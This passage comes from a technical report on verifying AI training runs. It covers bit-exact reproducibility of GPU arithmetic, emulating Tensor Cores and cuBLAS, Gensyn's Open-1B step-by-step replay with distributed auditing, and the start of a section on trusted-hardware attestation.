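| 4 | T4 | T1 | T2 | T3 |

No two processors add to the same total in the same turn, and T1 always receives its contributions from processors 1, 4, 3 and 2, in that order. Language models need a modified schedule because each token attends only to earlier ones, so some blocks take more work than others. On Nvidia's H800, the new schedules made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast, and complete transformer layers about 5% faster on average. The new order differs from FlashAttention-3's, so a trainer using one and an auditor using the other could get different bits even though both are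 deterministic.

In October 2026, Nvidia described deterministic pretraining with Megatron Core, its library for training on many GPUs. Rhyner and colleagues list the overhead as 2%. The guarantee covers repeated runs of one configuration, not a change of batch size, parallel layout or type of hardware. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility* page, a guide for reinforcement learning, the user has to turn on Megatron's deterministic mode, remove FlashAttention-3, make NCCL always use its ring algorithm, and forbid nondeterministic algorithms in another Nvidia library.

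Yang and colleagues describe the training software for DeepSeek's V4 model as deterministic and batch-invariant from end to end. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library because cuBLAS changes kernels as the batch changes. In the backward pass, each processor writes to its own buffer instead of using atomic additions, and the GPU adds the buffers in a fixed order. DeepSeek also turned off compiler shortcuts that can change rounding. In most major cases, its matrix multiplication reportedly performs as well as or better than the usual method of splitting long sums.

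Zhu and colleagues designed Unimatch to avoid choosing a common order. Where possible, each GPU computes complete entries of a result, leaving no partial sums to combine. Elsewhere, Unimatch converts the values to integers before adding them, which makes the order irrelevant. Over 300 training steps, the generating and training programs matched on all 16.6 billion tokens, although they divided the model among GPUs differently. Ordinary programs differed on 88.2% of tokens. A step took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as normal.

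By contrast, the slowest fixed-order system tested lost up to 91% of its training throughput, partly because it couldn't split the model across GPUs while generating text. But Unimatch's guarantee covers only the forward pass. Attention gradients still depend on how the GPUs divide long inputs, so an auditor who divides them differently could confirm the model's outputs and still compute a different weight update.

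### An auditor with different hardware

The word "reproducible" can mislead a client. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* guide, for example, uses it for runs with the same seed, configuration, hardware and software, but an independent auditor may have different hardware or software.

| System | What can change without changing the bits | Backward pass | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | nothing | yes | about 2% |
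| DASH | nothing | attention only | up to 1.28 times as fast as FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode |
| Thinking Machines' kernels | batch size | no | 61.5%, later 34.35% |
| Zhang and colleagues' tree | batch size, number of tensor-parallel GPUs | no | 22–63% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | batch size | yes | no overall figure |
| Unimatch | batch size, parallel layout | partly | −2% to 4% |
| RepOps (2025) | GPU model | yes | 58–374%, against FP32 |

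RepOps is the only system in this table that promises the same bits on different types of GPU. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that the documentation for cuDNN, Nvidia's neural network library, doesn't guarantee bitwise reproducibility across architectures for any routine. Unimatch requires GPUs that return the same bits for each instruction, which rules out many pairs of GPU models.

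Rhyner and colleagues list EasyScale, a training system from 2023, with an overhead below 1% when the type of GPU stays the same, but 236% for image networks across different Nvidia GPUs.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, show how much has to stay fixed. They ran the same autotuning search on an A100, an L40S and an H100, and it produced the same settings on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the settings for one of the nine. They also multiplied matrices in FP32 using Nvidia's own library, and the three GPUs did not all give the same result in any of the seven test cases.

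Cooper and colleagues' own kernels, called ReproFuse, matched in all seven. ReproFuse fixes the settings for each matrix shape, always uses fused multiply-add, and avoids Tensor Cores. It covers only the linear layers of a model during inference, and only on Nvidia GPUs. It runs 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the earlier FP32 method they compared it with.

RepOps' FP32 kernels avoid Tensor Cores too, because software can't control how a Tensor Core instruction does its additions. A trainer who wants floating-point Tensor Core speed can therefore promise bit-identical results only to auditors whose chips do these additions the same way.

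For many clients, it may be enough for two trainers to rent the same model of GPU and use Megatron's deterministic mode with identical layouts. At a 2% overhead, the two runs would cost 2.04 times as much as one ordinary run. With RepOps, two runs of Llama-1B on A100s would cost 3.34 times as much as one FP32 run. A referee who has to repeat a single operator could rent one matching GPU for an hour.

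Using the same hardware as the trainer is cheaper than using RepOps, but it is harder for an auditor who wants to check only a few steps. If the trainer used 1,000 GPUs, the simplest way to replay even one step is to rent 1,000 of the same GPUs and connect them in the same layout. Few companies can supply such a cluster, and one of them may be the trainer's own provider. The replay also becomes harder once cloud companies retire that GPU model, whereas anyone with the right version of RepOps could repeat the arithmetic on a later model.

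## Exact sums and bit-for-bit emulation of GPUs

RepOps is slow partly because it avoids Tensor Cores, whose order of addition software can't control. The trainer can keep the fast hardware and still get matching bits in two ways. It can add numbers without rounding, so that the order doesn't matter, or it can use the manufacturer's kernels unchanged and have the auditor emulate them.

### Sums without rounding

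The order of a sum affects the result only because the processor rounds the partial sums, and integers don't need rounding. When a GPU multiplies two 8-bit integers, the product is at most 16,384. If it adds the products in a 32-bit total, even 131,000 of the largest ones fit, and every order gives the same answer.

Fixed-point numbers, which are scaled integers, have the same advantage, but they need many bits to cover a wide range. FP64 numbers go from about 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴ to 2¹⁰²⁴, so an accumulator, which stores the running total, needs 2,098 bits to hold any of them exactly. For sums of products, Yang and colleagues give a width of 4,288 bits. With an accumulator this wide, the processor rounds only once, at the end. Such accumulators are slow because each fills dozens of machine words. Rhyner and colleagues cite a slowdown of up to 16-fold for matrix multiplication with ExBLAS, a library that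 uses them.

Another method takes less computation. It sorts the pieces of each number into a few bins by exponent and adds up each bin separately. Nvidia's *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* describes a version that gives the same bits on different Nvidia GPUs. With three bins, large sums take 20% to 30% longer on an H200. The version is designed for plain sums, but most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication.

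One AMD chip, the MI100, adds small groups of numbers exactly in hardware. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) found in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* that it adds four FP16 products to the running total and rounds only the result. A long sum is still rounded many times, so its bits depend on how the products are grouped.

### CertiSum: proving that nothing was rounded

Rhyner and colleagues' CertiSum, published in November 2026, relies on four-bit numbers having very few digits. Matrix units usually add the products of MXFP4 numbers in FP32, which often has enough precision to hold the exact sum. CertiSum lets the GPU multiply at full speed, checks which results are guaranteed to be exact, and recomputes the others.

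The 32 MXFP4 numbers in a block share a power-of-two scale. Each is a whole number from −12 to 12 multiplied by half that scale, and the product of two such whole numbers is at most 144. FP32 has 24 significant bits, so it holds every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) exactly. If all the scales in a row of the matrix were equal, FP32 could hold any sum of 116,000 of these products exactly.

Unequal scales use up this room. CertiSum measures a whole row in units of half its smallest scale, so a number in a block with eight times that scale becomes eight times as large. Call the resulting whole numbers a₁, a₂, … for one row and b₁, b₂, … for the other. The condition is

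T = |a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

Every partial sum is a whole number no larger than T, whatever the order of addition. FP32 can therefore represent it exactly, as long as the unit is neither too small nor too large for the format. CertiSum checks that condition separately.

Here is a dot product of four terms, with blocks of two numbers instead of 32. The first row's blocks have scales 1 and 4, and both of the second row's blocks have scale 1.

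| | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 | Term 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 3 | −0.5 | 24 | 4 |
| Second row | 1.5 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| First row in units of 0.5 | 6 | −1 | 48 | 8 |
| Second row in units of 0.5 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 8 |
| Product in units of 0.25 | 18 | −4 | −96 | 64 |

The products add up to −18 units, or −4.5. T is 18 + 4 + 96 + 64 = 182, far below 2²⁴, so no order of addition can cause rounding.

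The condition uses absolute values because positive and negative products can cancel, so a partial sum can be too large for FP32 to represent exactly even when the final sum is small.

Calculating T for every output would take as much work as the multiplication itself. CertiSum instead records three statistics for each row while it converts the numbers to MXFP4: the sum of the absolute values (L), the largest absolute value (M) and the sum of the squares (Q). T can't exceed any of

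LₐM_b,  MₐL_b,  √(QₐQ_b)

In the example these are 504, 816 and about 473, so the smallest is enough to prove that the result is exact. The check takes the same few operations however long the rows are, and each row's statistics can be reused for every output that uses the row.

If this test fails, CertiSum can apply the same bounds block by block, or calculate T by multiplying the matrices again using the absolute values of their entries. An output that fails these tests too may still be correct, but CertiSum recomputes it. To do so, it can split the sum into chunks short enough to pass the test, add the products in FP64 if they fit in 53 bits, or fall back on an integer accumulator of eighteen 32-bit words.

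Several GPUs can split a sum if they exchange their exact partial totals and round only after combining them. The scales also must not depend on how the GPUs divide the work, so CertiSum assigns numbers to blocks by their position in the full tensor. In attention, it keeps the numerator and denominator of the final fraction exact and rounds only their quotient.

### CertiSum's results and costs

Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200, using either one GPU or four. The losses matched bit for bit at every step, on both web text and computer code, and the hashes of the final weights and optimizer values also matched. To make the other parts of the calculation agree, both machines used the same lookup tables for some functions and the same rules for rounding exponentials.

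The runs were short and used only 4,096 tokens per step, and the four-GPU layout in this test didn't split any sum between GPUs. In a separate run on AMD hardware, the researchers changed the layout every 40 steps, including to layouts that do split sums, and the bits still matched those of a one-GPU run. An auditor who changes both the manufacturer and the layout should also get the same bits, but the experiments didn't test both changes together.

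On web text, 99.2% of matrix-product outputs needed at most 24 bits. The fast route handles a smaller share of the work, however, because CertiSum sends attention and nearly all weight-gradient products straight to exact kernels, which do 46% to 68% of the matrix arithmetic in a training step.

CertiSum's training steps took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than those of a similar MXFP4 program that doesn't guarantee exactness at the larger input shapes, and 15.4% to 77.3% longer at smaller shapes. At the larger shapes, CertiSum still ran 1 to 1.24 times as fast as ordinary BF16 training because four-bit arithmetic is so fast. The overhead also depends on the data. Switching from web text to computer code made CertiSum's steps 16% to 22% longer but hardly affected the ordinary programs. All these timings are from the MI350X.

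A client has to accept four-bit training to benefit from this. Rhyner and colleagues expect the idea to work for other formats with shared scales, but with eight-bit numbers fewer results would pass the test. The proof also assumes that the matrix unit keeps at least 24 bits while it adds, which isn't true of every chip and format. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Nvidia's Hopper and Lovelace GPUs add FP8 products with reduced precision, so a 24-bit test could wrongly approve FP8 results on those GPUs.

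### Hawkeye: working out what a Tensor Core does

CertiSum requires the trainer to change its arithmetic, whereas Hawkeye, by Badash and colleagues, works with the trainer's existing matrix kernels. The auditor only needs to know which GPU the trainer used, and then emulates its Tensor Cores on a CPU.

Badash and colleagues worked out the chips' undocumented rules by feeding them chosen numbers. The instruction they studied adds 16 products to a running total. To find how the chip groups these 17 terms, they took subsets of them and ran the instruction twice for each subset. In the first run, the terms in the subset were large numbers (±2²⁰) that cancelled, and every other term was 2⁻²⁰. In the second run, the terms in the subset were all zero and the others were unchanged. If the two results match, the large numbers cancelled before any small terms were lost to rounding, so the chip must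 add that subset first. On Ampere, the only subset that gave matching results was the running total and the first eight products.

To measure precision, they summed products equal to 1, −1 and 2⁻ᶜ, increasing c until the small term disappeared from the result. The smallest term that remained on Ampere was 2⁻²⁴.

The next test shows what happens to bits below that limit. Again, two products are 1 and −1, so the result depends on how the chip treats the third. Let u be 2⁻²⁴. The table compares three rounding rules with the A100's behaviour:

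| Third product | Round to nearest, ties to even | Round down | Cut off extra bits | Ampere's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5u | 0 | −u | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5u | 2u | u | u | u |
| 0.75u | u | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only cutting off the extra bits fits all four results. Always rounding up would have given u in the first row.

Further tests covered subnormal numbers and the final conversion to the output format. Badash and colleagues then wrote a simulator that follows the rules they found. For each group of products, it finds the largest exponent, shifts the other products to line up with it, cuts off the bits that fall outside the window, and adds what remains as integers.

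The simulators matched real GPUs on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 tiles. The work covers the Ampere, Hopper and Lovelace generations and the FP16, BF16 and FP8 formats. Random tests can't prove a match on every input, since 32 FP16 inputs alone have 2⁵¹² combinations. Researchers have also disagreed about the MI100. Khattak and colleagues found that it adds exactly, whereas an earlier study reported that it keeps only three extra bits. If an emulator disagrees with a trainer, it is therefore worth running the disputed operation on the real GPU before deciding which is wrong.

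Hawkeye covers only Nvidia, but other researchers have modelled more chips at the level of single instructions. Xie and colleagues built MMA-Sim, which reproduces eight Nvidia and two AMD generations, and checked each instruction on more than a million random inputs. Khattak and colleagues modelled three AMD generations and tested their models on 10 million inputs, but had no access to the fourth generation, which includes the MI350X. They later combined their AMD models with the Nvidia models from *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) in a single package.

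### Reconstructing cuBLAS

A sum of 4,096 terms in a large matrix product takes hundreds of instructions. To reproduce the product, the auditor needs an accurate model of one instruction and must also know how Nvidia's cuBLAS library chains and splits the instructions for each matrix shape.

Yang and colleagues recovered this information in September 2026 with a similar method. They fill a row with zeros except for a tiny number r and two large numbers, L and −L. In FP16, they use L = 1,024 and r = 2⁻¹⁵, so adding r to L in FP32 gives L. The output is r if L and −L cancel before r is added, and 0 if r is added to L first.

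In one example, the sum has 576 terms, numbered from 0. The researchers put r at position 0 and move the pair L, −L along the row:

| Position of L | Output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 191 | 0 | L is in the same part as r and swallows it |
| 192 to 382 | r | L and −L cancel within the second part |
| 383 | 0 | L and −L are in different parts, and L swallows r when the parts are combined |
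| 384 onwards | r | L and −L cancel within the third part |

The library must therefore add three parts of 192 terms separately and then combine them.

Yang and colleagues turned the results into tables that give the right order for each shape, and wrote Triton kernels that follow it. The kernels match cuBLAS 12 and 13 on the GB300, GB200 and H100, in FP16, BF16 and FP8. In the largest FP16 test on the GB300, 110,753 of 110,813 random shapes gave identical bytes.

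The other 60 exposed a bug in cuBLAS. For certain very long sums, the library drops the last few terms, so a sum of 8,648 ones comes out as 8,640. An auditor would have to reproduce the bug to match the trainer's exact bits for such a shape.

The new kernels ran at 50% to 100% of cuBLAS's speed on matrix shapes from real language models, and some ran faster when they also performed the operation that follows the multiplication. Yang and colleagues did not test the kernels in training. They describe the order of addition in attention only in theory, and they lacked the resources to test whether one recorded order gives the same bits on different machines.

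### Emulating a whole model

Badash and colleagues left full models, attention and convolution to future work. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) went further and emulated a forward pass of Qwen3-4B on CPUs. Besides the Tensor Cores, the emulator has to copy the GPU's approximate circuits for functions such as exponentials. Cankaya ran these circuits on every possible 32-bit input and saved the outputs in tables. The emulator also copies the attention kernel FlashAttention-2 and merges some multiplications with additions, as the compiler does.

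For an attention block with 4,000 tokens, the emulator matched an A100 on all of the roughly 71 million intermediate values. The model's other main type of block matched on the A100, L40, L40S and H100, except for short inputs on the H100, where cuBLAS sometimes used a kernel that Cankaya hadn't modelled. At 100 tokens, 37.9% of one layer's outputs differed. Yang and colleagues' reconstruction covers cuBLAS on the H100, so it might fill this gap.

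The trainer doesn't have to slow down its kernels for this kind of check, but it must record the GPU model, the software versions, how it divided the work between GPUs, and the batch size of each pass. Cankaya also found that the verifier may not need the same GPU model as the trainer. In tests of a 7-billion-parameter model, an H100 and an H200 gave identical results, although an A40 and an A100, both from the Ampere generation, did not.

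Cankaya's emulator doesn't cover the backward pass or the summing of gradients across GPUs. Both can use atomic additions, and an emulator can't reproduce the order of those additions if nobody recorded it, so the trainer would still have to switch to deterministic kernels. That is much easier than using the same order of addition on every type of hardware.

### Who pays for matching bits

With CertiSum, the trainer does the extra work of computing exact sums on every step, whether or not anyone checks the run. An auditor who repeats the run does about the same amount of work. Emulation shifts most of the extra work to the auditor.

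| Method | Extra time for the trainer | Speed of the auditor's matrix products | Hardware for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiSum | 11.8–60.5% over ordinary MXFP4 at larger shapes | similar to the trainer's | MI350X or GB200 |
| Reconstructed cuBLAS | none for matrix products | 50–100% of cuBLAS | the trainer's type of GPU |
| Hawkeye on a CPU | none for matrix products | over 100,000 times slower than an A100's peak | an ordinary processor |

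Hawkeye took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro, while an A100 running at its peak 16-bit speed would need less than half a millisecond. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so for a model with a billion weights and 4.72 million tokens per step, the batch size of Open-1B, emulating a single step would take one M4 Pro about four months. Badash and colleagues didn't optimise their code, and they suggest a faster version for GPUs, but emulation on CPUs is far too slow for a full replay.

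Cankaya is more optimistic about inference. Counting only raw operations, Cankaya estimates that about three large server processors could check 3,200 conversations of 6,000 tokens each per day, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Cankaya also allows for at least a tenfold overhead from emulation. At Hawkeye's measured speed, the same job would need about 16,000 M4 Pros, so the tenfold figure looks too low unless someone writes a much faster emulator. Cankaya's plan also relies on random sampling, which is a poor defence against a trainer that plants a backdoor in one training step.

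Emulation is much more practical for a referee in a scheme like Verde, who has to repeat only one operation. A referee who knows the library's order of addition could settle a dispute over a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix product on an ordinary computer in under a minute. Computing just one entry on which the trainers disagree would take a few microseconds. The two trainers would still need GPUs that give the same bits.

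## Open-1B: replaying the steps of a 48-GPU training run

Open-1B is a language model that Gensyn trained so that an auditor with one machine can replay any training step and get the same bits. Gensyn published it in September 2026, along with the data, the training code and a program for auditors. Gensyn trained the model, which has 1.61 billion weights, on about 400 billion tokens using six servers, or *nodes*, with eight H100 GPUs each.

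RepOps makes the arithmetic inside each device match, but a cluster also divides every batch among its GPUs and adds up their results. In the main phase of Open-1B's training, each step used 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Each GPU received 24 of these and processed them in six micro-batches of four, so the cluster had to add up the gradients of 288 micro-batches before updating the weights. An auditor working alone has to find the same 1,152 sequences and add the 288 gradients in the same grouping, or the hashes won't match.

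### One stream of text for any number of GPUs

With an ordinary data loader, the order of the examples depends on the number of GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues instead define a single stream of text before dividing it among the GPUs.

Three random number generators determine the stream, and their seeds depend only on constants of the run. One picks whether the next document comes from general web pages, educational web pages, code, or scientific and mathematical text. Another shuffles the files within each of these four sources, and the last shuffles the documents within each file. Some seeds depend on the source's name, which the program hashes with SHA-256 because Python's built-in hash function can give a different value each time a program starts. The program then joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens, one more than the model reads, because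 the model has to predict the token after each token it reads.

With R GPUs, GPU r gets every window whose number leaves a remainder of r when divided by R. For example, GPU 5 gets windows 5, 53, 101 and so on with 48 GPUs, and would get 5, 29, 53 and so on with 24. Each step covers the same 1,152 windows in both cases.

An auditor who starts in the middle of the run doesn't have to regenerate the stream from the beginning, because a small record gives the position in it: how many documents the run has taken from each source, the state of the generator that picks sources, and any leftover tokens that don't yet fill a window.

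### A fixed order for adding gradients

The cluster adds gradients in two stages. Each of a node's eight GPUs stores an eighth of the weights and optimizer values. In the first stage, called *reduce-scatter*, the node adds up the gradients from its GPUs and gives each GPU the eighth of the total for the weights it stores. In the second stage, an all-reduce combines the totals from the six nodes, which hold identical copies of the model.

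Nvidia's NCCL library would normally handle both the reduce-scatter and the all-reduce, adding numbers in an order that depends on the cluster. Donaghy and colleagues replaced both operations. In their reduce-scatter, the GPUs first exchange the pieces, and each GPU then adds the eight it received, always in order from GPU 0 to GPU 7. In their all-reduce, the nodes add their totals in pairs, then combine the pairs.

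Averaging also needed a rule, because Open-1B's main phase had six micro-batches per GPU and six nodes, and processors differ in how they divide by six. A CPU divides and rounds the result correctly, whereas an Nvidia GPU multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6, which can change the last bit. In three-digit decimal arithmetic, for example, 5 ÷ 6 gives 0.833, but 5 × 0.167 gives 0.835. The cluster and the auditors therefore both multiply by the rounded value. Dividing by eight would not have caused this problem, because binary arithmetic can represent 1/8 exactly.

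### Pairing six nodes on one machine

The auditor's program does the work of the 48 GPUs one after another. It adds up the six micro-batch gradients for each GPU, then adds the results from the eight GPUs of each node in order. This gives one average for each of the six nodes, labelled n₀ to n₅. The program computes these averages one at a time but has to pair them as the cluster did.

It does this with a method that resembles counting in binary. The program keeps a stack of partial sums. If a new sum covers as many nodes as the one on top of the stack, the program adds the two, then checks whether it can combine the result with the next sum down.

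| Node finished | Partial sums on the stack |
|---|---|
| n₀ | n₀ |
| n₁ | n₀ + n₁ |
| n₂ | n₀ + n₁ and n₂ |
| n₃ | (n₀ + n₁) + (n₂ + n₃) |
| n₄ | (n₀ + n₁) + (n₂ + n₃) and n₄ |
| n₅ | (n₀ + n₁) + (n₂ + n₃) and n₄ + n₅ |

Two partial sums remain, one for four nodes and one for two. The program adds them to get

((n₀ + n₁) + (n₂ + n₃)) + (n₄ + n₅)

It then multiplies the result by 1/6 and updates the weights.

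A simple running total could give different bits. Suppose n₀ is 16,777,216 for some weight and the other five values are 1. FP32 can't represent 16,777,217, so a running total rounds back to 16,777,216 after each addition. The paired sum loses only the 1 from n₁, because the other four 1s are first added in pairs to make 2s, and gives 16,777,220.

Pairing also saves memory compared with storing every node's gradient until the end. One gradient for the whole model takes about 6.4 gigabytes in FP32. With six nodes, the program holds at most three of these at once, and it moves to disk any that it isn't currently adding.

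The paper's text combines the leftover sums starting with the largest block, while its pseudocode starts with the smallest. The order makes no difference for six nodes, because there are only two blocks and a + b equals b + a even in floating point. But seven nodes would leave blocks of four, two and one, and the two orders could give different bits.

The number of GPUs affects how the gradients are grouped, though not the order of the data. If Gensyn had used four nodes, the model would have trained on the same text at each step, but each GPU would have processed nine micro-batches, and the sums could have rounded differently. The specification of such a run must therefore include the cluster's layout and any changes to it during training.

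### What reproducibility cost

Donaghy and colleagues timed the same model in ordinary PyTorch on the same cluster. The table gives tokens per second and, in brackets, the share of the H100's peak 16-bit speed that the run achieved.

| | One node | Six nodes |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, BF16 | 288,000 (40.5%) | 1,136,000 (26.6%) |
| RepOps, BF16 | 23,600 (3.3%) | 129,100 (3.0%) |
| RepOps, 8-bit integers | 42,100 (5.9%) | 217,500 (5.1%) |

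The 8-bit version, which Gensyn used for Open-1B, was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on one node and 5.2 times slower on six. The gap narrowed partly because the cluster's slow network slowed PyTorch more. On a faster network, the gap would probably stay closer to the one-node figure.

These timings leave out hashing. Hashing took about six of the 28 seconds in a typical step because the program first copied the state from the GPUs to ordinary memory, and it added more than five days to the whole run. With hashing, six nodes processed 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times fewer than PyTorch. Training took 27.8 days, while PyTorch would have needed about four. Donaghy and colleagues expect hashing on the GPUs to remove nearly all of the six seconds.

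Donaghy and colleagues chose 8-bit integers for speed. Integer sums are exact in any order, so RepOps can leave them to the Tensor Cores. But the 8-bit model finished training with a loss about 0.2 nats higher than that of the same model trained in BF16 with PyTorch. A nat is the unit of loss when the calculation uses natural logarithms, and a gap of 0.2 nats means that the model gives the correct next token a probability about 18% lower on average. Donaghy and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's loss on held-out text. A rough extrapolation of that curve suggests that making up 0.2 nats through longer training would take about five times as much data.

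The 8-bit format also made training unstable. Converting a weight to an 8-bit integer requires a step size, the gap between neighbouring values. Gensyn at first had these step sizes learned during training, but after about 2,000 training steps they had drifted enough to make the gradients grow out of control. The program now recalculates them from the weights at every training step, which adds about 2% to the running time. Rounding values up or down at random is the standard remedy for instability in low precision, but it would have required a reproducible random number generator inside the optimizer.

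Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OLMo trained on ten times as much data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to 8-bit training.

### Fifteen minutes per step

The one-node timing gives an estimate of how long a replay takes. Eight H100s process 42,100 tokens per second without hashing, so one should process about 5,260. A step in the main phase has 4,718,592 tokens:

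4,718,592 / 5,260 ≈ 897 seconds ≈ 15 minutes

Gensyn used smaller batches at the start of training and larger ones at the end, so the time varies:

| Phase | Steps (approximate) | Tokens per step | Replay on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 1,270 | 3.1 million | 10 minutes |
| Main | 75,450 | 4.7 million | 15 minutes |
| Late | 4,240 | 9.4 million | 30 minutes |

Replaying all 400 billion tokens on one H100 would take about 76 million seconds, or 2.4 years. Real replays would be somewhat slower, because the estimate leaves out hashing and moving partial sums to disk. Donaghy and colleagues don't report replay times for an H100 or for the laptops and ordinary processors that their program also supports.

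A full replay needs at least 21,000 GPU-hours. The original run used about 32,000, and an ordinary PyTorch run would have used about 4,700. Training a model this way and then auditing every step therefore takes more than 11 times the computation of one ordinary run. Two deterministic runs on identical clusters would take far less computation, but the second party would need 48 matching GPUs. An Open-1B auditor needs only one GPU, which can be a different model from those used in training.

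Larger runs would be much harder to replay. In August 2026, the open-source Marin project began training a model with 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports a plan to use 18 trillion tokens over about three months. This training would take at least 600 times as much arithmetic as Open-1B's, so one H100 working at the same speed would need well over a thousand years to replay it. The weights alone would fill more than a terabyte in 16-bit form, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers of large models also often split individual matrix multiplications between GPUs, which Open-1B's cluster did not do. An auditor would then have to reproduce the order in which the GPUs' partial results were added.

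### Dividing the audit among many people

Gensyn addresses the 2.4 years with *collective verification*, in which many auditors each replay a few steps and certify that the results match. Gensyn published a hash for every step but a full checkpoint only every hundred steps. Each checkpoint takes about 16 gigabytes, so the roughly 810 checkpoints take about 13 terabytes. Saving one for every step would have taken 1.3 petabytes.

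To check a step between checkpoints, an auditor needs the state that the step starts from, and Donaghy and colleagues don't explain how to get it. The auditor could replay every step since the previous checkpoint. To check the step that follows state 3,050, for example, the auditor would first replay 50 steps, which takes 12.5 hours on an H100. If a different auditor checked each step this way, they would together do about 50 times as much work as one full replay.

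It makes more sense for each auditor to replay all 100 steps between two checkpoints. One H100 takes about 25 hours to replay such a segment from the main phase. With one H100 each, 810 auditors could cover the whole run in a little over two days, because the segments at the end have longer steps and take that long to replay.

Alternatively, Gensyn or another auditor could recreate a state between checkpoints and send it. The recipient could check the state against the published hash instead of trusting the sender. Gensyn's hashes also cover the gradients and the batch, so the sender might have to supply those too.

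Besides the weights and optimizer values, the starting state also has to include any pause in updates and the position in the data stream. Gensyn's program skipped five updates whenever a gradient was unusually large, which happened twice, and an auditor who starts partway through such a pause needs to know about it. The record of the data position includes leftover tokens, and if the trainer supplies it, those tokens could contain text from outside the agreed data. Auditors can prevent this by regenerating the stream from the seed and the dataset, which doesn't require any training.

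### When separate certificates add up

Suppose one auditor certifies the segment from C₀ to C₁₀₀, another the segment from C₁₀₀ to C₂₀₀, and so on. If C₀ is the state in the specification and every segment is correct, every checkpoint up to the final model is correct. Each auditor must start from a state with the same hash as the one where the previous segment ended, and the final hash must match the weights that Gensyn released. As with spot checks, tampering in a segment that nobody replays would go unnoticed.

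If auditors chose segments at random, about 37% of them would still have no auditor after 810 choices, and covering every segment would take about 5,900 choices on average. A public list of unchecked segments would avoid most of the duplicate choices.

Every segment also needs at least one honest auditor. The expected hashes are public, so a lazy auditor can certify a segment without replaying it. A trainer that tampered with a segment could also volunteer to audit it under several names. Suppose each certificate independently has a 10% chance of being worthless. With three certificates per segment, an average of 0.8 segments in the run would have no honest auditor. With five, the average falls to 0.008. These figures don't apply if the trainer can choose who audits which segment, so a client should assign the segments itself or count only certificates from auditors it knows.

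A false accusation is easier to handle because anyone who doubts a reported mismatch can replay the segment. The parties could also use Verde, the dispute procedure of Arun and colleagues, to narrow the disagreement to one operator.

Donaghy and colleagues don't say how many steps outsiders have verified, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no published count elsewhere. They report that engineering problems interrupted the run, so Gensyn completed it in seven parts, restarting each time from the latest checkpoint. The restarts repeated some steps, and the team used the hashes to confirm that the results matched. This is evidence that the run was deterministic on Gensyn's cluster, but it doesn't test whether an outsider with different hardware gets the same bits.

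### Relying on the developer's software

Gensyn developed the method, trained the model and wrote the only detailed account of the results. It also has a financial interest in the method's success. On 15 December 2025, the Gensyn Foundation's *Gensyn Launches $AI Token Sale on Sonar* announced the sale of a digital token for the company's computing network, which it advertises as having "deterministic verification".

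Every auditor uses RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. A bug or deliberate flaw in the library could affect the original run and every replay in the same way, and the hashes would match however many auditors took part. An auditor could guard against large errors by also running a few steps in ordinary PyTorch and checking that the results are close, but this check would have the same weaknesses as any other that allows a tolerance.

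Auditors also need a compatible version of the library. Gensyn's documentation for its inference tool, which also uses RepOps, warns that an update to one kernel changed its output bits, so some older receipts may no longer pass verification. If a similar change affected Open-1B's kernels, an honest replay with the new version would fail, and auditors would need a copy of the old one.

An independent version of RepOps would remove much of this dependence, but its developers would have to match every rounding decision, and the Open-1B paper doesn't give enough detail for that. For example, it leaves out the formulas RepOps uses for exponentials.

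## Attestation by trusted hardware

Unlike replay, *attestation* doesn't need a second party with enough hardware to repeat the training. The trainer runs the job inside a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, a protected part of a computer that other software, including the operating system, can't read or change. The chip signs a statement about the software it loaded there, and the client checks the signature. This takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof, but the client has to trust the chip.

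### How a chip signs for its software

On a server, the protected area is usually a whole virtual machine. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the server's owner can't read. When the virtual machine starts, the processor also hashes its initial code and settings, and this hash is the *measurement*.

To get an attestation, the client sends the processor a fresh random number, called a nonce. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce together, using a key that the manufacturer has certified. The client checks that the certificate comes from the manufacturer and that the nonce and measurement match the ones it sent and expected, respectively. The nonce stops the trainer from presenting an old attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence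 is only as strong as the chip's design, the manufacturer's attestation service and the client's list of approved measurements, which must be up to date.

Training also needs GPUs, which need their own protection. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how Nvidia links them to the processor. Each GPU has a secret key fused into the chip and starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed. The GPU and its driver, which runs inside the protected virtual machine, agree on a shared encryption key. They then encrypt everything they send each other and add a tag that reveals any change. They also count messages, so an attacker can't record one and resend it later. The GPU accepts work only after it has passed attestation.

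### An attested training job

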